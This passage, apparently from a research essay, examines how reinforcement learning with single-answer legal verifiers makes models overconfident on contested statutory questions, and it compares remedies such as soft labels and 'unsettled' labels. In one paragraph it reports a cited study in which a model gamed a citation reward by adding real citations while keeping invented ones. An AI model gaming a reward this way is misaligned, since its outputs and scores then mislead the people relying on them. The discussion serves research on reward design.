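The abstention rule works for a disputed item only if the model remains uncertain. Charlie, from the earlier example, spends 212 days at boarding school and 153 at his mother's. If the regulations left his case open and seven out of ten tax lawyers would call her home his principal place of abode, a verifier that encodes the majority view would return "yes" for Charlie and for every child like him.

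Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, samples a group of responses to the same item and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. The table shows three possible groups of 20 responses to Charlie's case, using the rewards of 1, 0 and −3.

| Group | Average reward | "Yes", compared with average | Abstaining, compared with average | "No", compared with average |
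|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 yes, 10 abstain, 3 no | −0.1 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| 9 yes, 10 abstain, 1 no | 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −3.3 |
| 10 yes, 10 abstain | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | None left |

(GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, which doesn't change the signs.)

At first, training slightly reinforces abstaining, as it should for a model that is 70% sure, but it reinforces "yes" much more and strongly suppresses "no". Once the model has mostly stopped answering "no", its attempts nearly always succeed, and the reward for abstaining falls below the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves more generally that GRPO makes a model more likely to earn the reward than the model it started from.

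The model has correctly learned to predict the encoder. By the end of training it can predict the program's output with near certainty, but that certainty no longer reflects any doubt about the law.

Training a model to report its confidence honestly doesn't solve this. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a model for an answer and its confidence in that answer. They scored the answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtracted the squared gap between that score and the confidence. On general questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%).

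Damani and colleagues also prove that this reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of matching the stored answer. In Charlie's case, that probability is close to 1 once the model has learned the encoder's rule. A model that answers "yes" with 70% confidence, because seven out of ten lawyers would agree, gets a reward of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. It would get 1 with 100% confidence, so training would push its confidence away from the 70% of lawyers who agree.

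The argument is weaker when every disputed question is new. An encoder's view of school terms reveals little about how the same person reads "member of such household", so a model might remain unsure and abstain. If a model abstained on every attempt from the start, it would learn nothing from the item under GRPO, because all the rewards would be equal. The danger is greatest when a single program labels thousands of similar cases, which is also when an encoding saves the most work.

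The model can learn that Charlie's case is disputed only if the labels reflect the dispute. Suppose that each time the case comes up, a randomly chosen lawyer supplies the gold answer. "Yes" then earns 1 point seven times out of ten and loses 3 points otherwise. That averages −0.2 however long training continues, so abstaining remains the better choice. Without the penalty, if a match scored 1 point and everything else 0, "yes" would average 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and the model would still learn to answer "yes" every time.

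Evidence from outside law suggests that training on single answers makes models worse at recognising disputes. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, had models predict what share of annotators would give a post a label such as hate speech. They compared models trained with verifiable rewards to models trained from the same base on human preferences. Where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority, the models trained with verifiable rewards made the closer prediction in only 18% of comparisons. On random samples, where annotators mostly agreed, they did so in 62%. Most of these models were smaller ones trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

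*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention and poor calibration among the side effects of this training, but adds that they are neither inevitable nor unique to it.

### Recent training on legal rewards

Researchers already train legal models against single answers. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) combines rewards for matching a reference answer, using the required format, and "legal validity". Another language model assigns the validity reward by comparing the response with a standard answer. On a contested item, the reference-answer and validity rewards would both penalise the answer of a lawyer who held the other view. *LegalΔ* (2025) reports improved model confidence as one of its gains. This is useful where the law is clear but may be harmful on a contested item.

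Rewarding the parts of legal reasoning that are easy to check also causes problems. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gave a model an extra reward based on the share of its cited statutes that were real. The model could raise this share by adding real citations without removing the invented ones. For example, if one of four citations is invented, adding six real ones raises the share from 75% to 90%. Ordinary GRPO achieved a higher citation reward than the paper's own method but did worse on the underlying legal task.

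The labelling instructions in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) define an abstention as a response that gives no answer because the information is insufficient, unavailable or uncertain. A response that reaches a conclusion counts as an attempt, even if it includes caveats. "Probably yes, though a court might count only the days at home" would therefore count as an attempt, as would a plain "yes".

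In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose using formally encoded law as the reward. A language model translates legal texts into a formal language, and a separate program checks the result. A translation earns full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests drawn from legal commentary and worked examples. They call this a "perfect reward signal", but it is only as good as the tests. If the commentaries take one side on boarding school, the model will learn that side.

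One of their examples, German filing deadlines, suits the method well because lawyers have little to dispute. If an event on January 31 starts a one-month period, the period ends on the last day of February, or on the next working day if that is a weekend or holiday. Heydari and Leowald admit that an encoding might contain the wrong rule, and that no formal system can decide whether an activity is "economic in nature", a question in US constitutional law. They had not yet tested their design against other systems.

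No published study seems to have trained a model on statutory items that experts had found contested. The closest is probably Xu and colleagues' experiment with judges' vote shares, which concerned a human rights treaty and barely changed the model's predictions. Methods for training on ambiguous labels do exist, such as *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which uses GRPO. But the case for using each of the following remedies in law still rests on argument and results from other fields.

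| Remedy | What the builder would do with Charlie's case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop disputed items | Leave the case out | Enough experts to find the disputes |
| Declare one reading | State that school terms count as time at home, and store "yes" | Finding and writing down every convention |
| Soft label | Store 0.7 | Opinions from many lawyers |
| Several encodings | Reward "yes" only if every program returns it | More teams of encoders |
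| "Unsettled" label | Store "unsettled" | A panel of experts and a rule for when a split is large enough |
| Ranking of authorities | Store the answer of the highest source that decides the point | Legal research on each item, and later updates |

### Dropping or rewriting items

Developers who follow OpenAI's advice would drop disputed items or rewrite them. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to training one of its models on a custom reward, the company recommends checking whether experts who work independently, with only the model's instructions and information, reach the same answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, which includes tax analysis and legal review, adds that if two careful people often disagree, the developer should rewrite the prompt, add context or split the task until experts agree. (OpenAI is now winding this service down.)

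The advice is good when a fact is missing or the instructions are unclear, but rewriting a contested item can remove the legal question. If the story had Charlie at home for 200 days, both readings would give "yes", but the item would no longer test whether school terms count. Dropping contested items limits the benchmark to law on which experts agree, and a model trained on it gets no examples where doubt about the law is the right response.

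In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried rewriting the rules. They took 56 rules from Claude's constitution, a list of principles Anthropic wrote to guide its model. Five other models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, the judges were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations.

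He and colleagues then chose five rules that produced a lot of disagreement and used a model to search for better wording. To measure disagreement, they prompted a judge model to interpret each rule in 12 ways based on legal practice, such as narrowly or according to its purpose. They scored the 12 verdicts by entropy, which is 0 if all agree and 1 if they split evenly. Average entropy started between 0.27 and 0.41 and fell below 0.1 for all five rules.

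One of the rules had required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A response that describes Roman slavery without comment would probably satisfy the new rule but might break the old one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can produce consistent judgements without matching its author's intent. An AI company can amend its own rules, but a benchmark that rewords section 7703(b) until everyone agrees no longer tests the tax code.

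### Declaring one reading

A builder could keep the statute unchanged and state in the item the encoder's assumptions that were previously hidden in the code. The question would become whether Alice's home is Charlie's principal place of abode if terms at boarding school count as time at home. Lawyers on both sides of the dispute could then answer "yes".

Experiments by He and colleagues offer some support for this. When they told all five judges which interpretive approach to use, disagreement usually fell, though for some rules only a few of the approaches helped. SARA already does part of this. Jurayj and colleagues explain that its edited statutes give models a task they can solve even without internet access or "human-like abilities to process ambiguity".

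Declared rules work particularly well for tax forms, which break a return into defined calculations. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to translate forms and instructions into programs, then checking each cell against returns prepared by people and repairing the errors. The programs got all 51 test returns completely right, while the best language model working alone reached 66%. But somebody has to enter Alice's filing status on the form, so the form can't settle it.

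The main weakness of this remedy is that encoders can declare only the conventions they notice. An independent second encoding would help reveal others. The declaration can also get lost when somebody copies the item, as happened when OpenAI used SARA's edited statutes to demonstrate GPT-4. Even if the declaration stays with the item, a high score shows only that the model can apply stated assumptions. The item doesn't test whether the model would have chosen those assumptions or could identify them as ones other lawyers reject.

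### Recording the split

A soft label for Charlie's case would be 0.7, the share of lawyers who answer "yes". The model outputs its own estimate, and the penalty is the squared difference between the two. An estimate of 0.7 has no penalty, an estimate of 1 has a penalty of 0.09, and an estimate of 0 has a penalty of 0.49. Ni and colleagues trained two small models this way on their annotators' votes.

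Ten lawyers give only a rough estimate of how the profession splits. If the true share is 70%, the margin of error on ten opinions is about 28 percentage points. That is a serious problem for a test that scores individual items, but less so for training. If p is the true share, q is the model's estimate, and the label is the average of n random lawyers' votes, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

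The second term doesn't depend on q, so the best estimate is still p, even with one lawyer per item. A builder who can afford 1,000 opinions could therefore collect one on each of 1,000 items instead of ten on each of 100. This works only if the lawyers come from a wide pool and the model learns patterns across items instead of memorising each label.

In their position paper on human label variation, Xu and colleagues call on developers to release every annotator's label in preference data. They ran no new experiments, but they cite Zhang and colleagues, who found disagreement in more than 30% of examples in two well-known preference data sets. Pure mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of these cases. One of the data sets, HelpSteer2, originally included only the average of five annotators' scores, and its builders later released the individual scores. Xu and colleagues also want annotators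 to reflect the population the model is meant for, which for statutes would mean competent lawyers.

A soft label of 0.7 records that seven out of ten lawyers read the section one way, which can be accurate whether or not the question has a single right answer. Critics can rightly object that a majority of annotators does not make law, but a soft label doesn't have to imply that it does. The objection applies more strongly to a stored "yes", which treats one person's vote as the law.

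The objection does limit how a builder should use votes. If the highest court has decided a point, its answer should prevail over a survey of lawyers who missed the ruling. The builder also has to remove mistakes before counting votes. Otherwise, leaving out the waitress's cash tips would get a soft label of 0.7, because seven of the ten tax preparers left them out.

### Using several encodings

A verifier could instead run programs from several independent teams and give a reward only when all the programs return the same answer. But if every response to a disputed item gets zero reward, the model learns nothing from that item under GRPO. It may then answer Charlie's case as confidently as it learned to answer settled ones.

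Picking one of the programs at random for each response would be better. If two programs disagree, any answer scores (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average, so the model learns to abstain. If three programs split two to one, the more common answer still loses a third of a point on average. If four programs split three to one, the more common answer scores the same on average as abstaining.

The main objection, apart from the price of the extra encodings, is that the teams can share a doubtful convention, just as the builders of tax engines can. Simulated interpreters like He and colleagues' are much cheaper but may have the same problem. All five of their judge models tended to read rules broadly without instructions on how to interpret them, so a panel of such models could agree on a reading that many lawyers would reject.

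A single program can sometimes signal that a statute is ambiguous. Heydari and Leowald build on Catala, a programming language for law, which returns a conflict error if two exceptions to a rule both apply. They treat this error as a sign of ambiguity. But the error appears only if the encoder wrote both exceptions into the program. A program that only counts Charlie's school terms would return "yes" without a warning.

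### An "unsettled" label

Calling the law unsettled is a claim that can be wrong, while abstaining only indicates that the model can't give an answer. For example, if Alice's divorce decree dates from 2017, the statute settles whether she was married in 2012. A model that can't follow the statute should abstain rather than call the question unsettled. A benchmark with a separate "unsettled" label, like the "ambiguous" label for the insurance dispute about the convertible, can test whether a model distinguishes unsettled questions from those it can't answer.

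OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning uses a similar label. In its example, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with "yes", "no" or "needs review". The policy doesn't mention whether the company encrypts data in transit, so the right label is "needs review". Half the reward depends on the label and half on a written explanation. The doubt in this example comes from missing information, but the same design could work for contested law. For Charlie's case, a good explanation would have to give both readings and the reason for each.

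The builder still has to decide how large a split makes a question unsettled. If an item counts as settled when at least eight out of ten lawyers agree, about 38% of questions that split the profession 70/30 would count as settled by chance. A model could also learn to answer "unsettled" when it is unsure, unless that answer is penalized on settled items as much as any other wrong answer.

### Ranking the authorities

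A builder can avoid counting votes by stating which legal sources the benchmark accepts and which prevails when they conflict. The gold answer then comes from the highest source that decides the point. Legal systems already work partly this way. He et al. give as examples the rule that US federal law overrides conflicting state law and the doctrine that courts must follow earlier rulings.

Heydari and Leowald describe a theory by the philosopher John Horty that shows how precedents could determine labels. Suppose a court has held that a moped counts as a vehicle under a park's ban because its motor and dangerous speed outweigh its recreational use. A later court must treat a motorised scooter the same way if it poses the same danger. It must let in a child's tricycle, because no reason for a ban applies. It may decide either way on an ambulance, because the emergency is a reason the first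 court never weighed. The labels would be "yes" for the scooter, "no" for the tricycle and, until a court rules, "unsettled" for the ambulance.

This remedy gives the gold answer a basis that a lawyer can check, but somebody still has to decide how far each precedent reaches. Heydari and Leowald mention a case in which an appeals court got this wrong, according to the Supreme Court. In *Stewart v. Dutra*, the appeals court had to decide whether a dredge was a vessel, and it treated the question as settled by its earlier ruling that a similar floating platform was not one. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 2005 and held that the dredge was a vessel. Until then, a benchmark label that matched the appeals court's answer would have had good authority behind it, so each label needs a source and a date.

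### One answer for the taxpayer

A model can recommend one answer and report the doubt separately. Xu and colleagues compare this to a divided court, which issues a single binding judgment and publishes the dissents with it. This approach addresses another objection to recording disputes, which is that taxpayers need one answer. Alice, for example, has to put one filing status on her return and can't enter a 70% probability of being unmarried.

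Damani and colleagues' reward could teach a model to do this if the gold answers came from a varied group of lawyers instead of a single encoding. On a disputed item, for example, the lawyers might split 70/30 in favor of "yes".

| Response | Average reward |
|---|---|
| "Yes", with 70% confidence | 0.49 |
| "Yes", with 100% confidence | 0.40 |
| "No", with 30% confidence | 0.09 |

The best response gives Alice the answer most lawyers would give and a fair estimate of how many would agree. She can file her return and still know to keep Charlie's term dates, or to pay for advice if a lot of money depends on the point.

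A tax agency has a stronger reason than a benchmark builder to want a single answer, because it must treat similar families alike. If the law allows, it can choose a reading and settle the question by regulation. A benchmark builder who chooses a reading is only setting a convention, and should label it as one.
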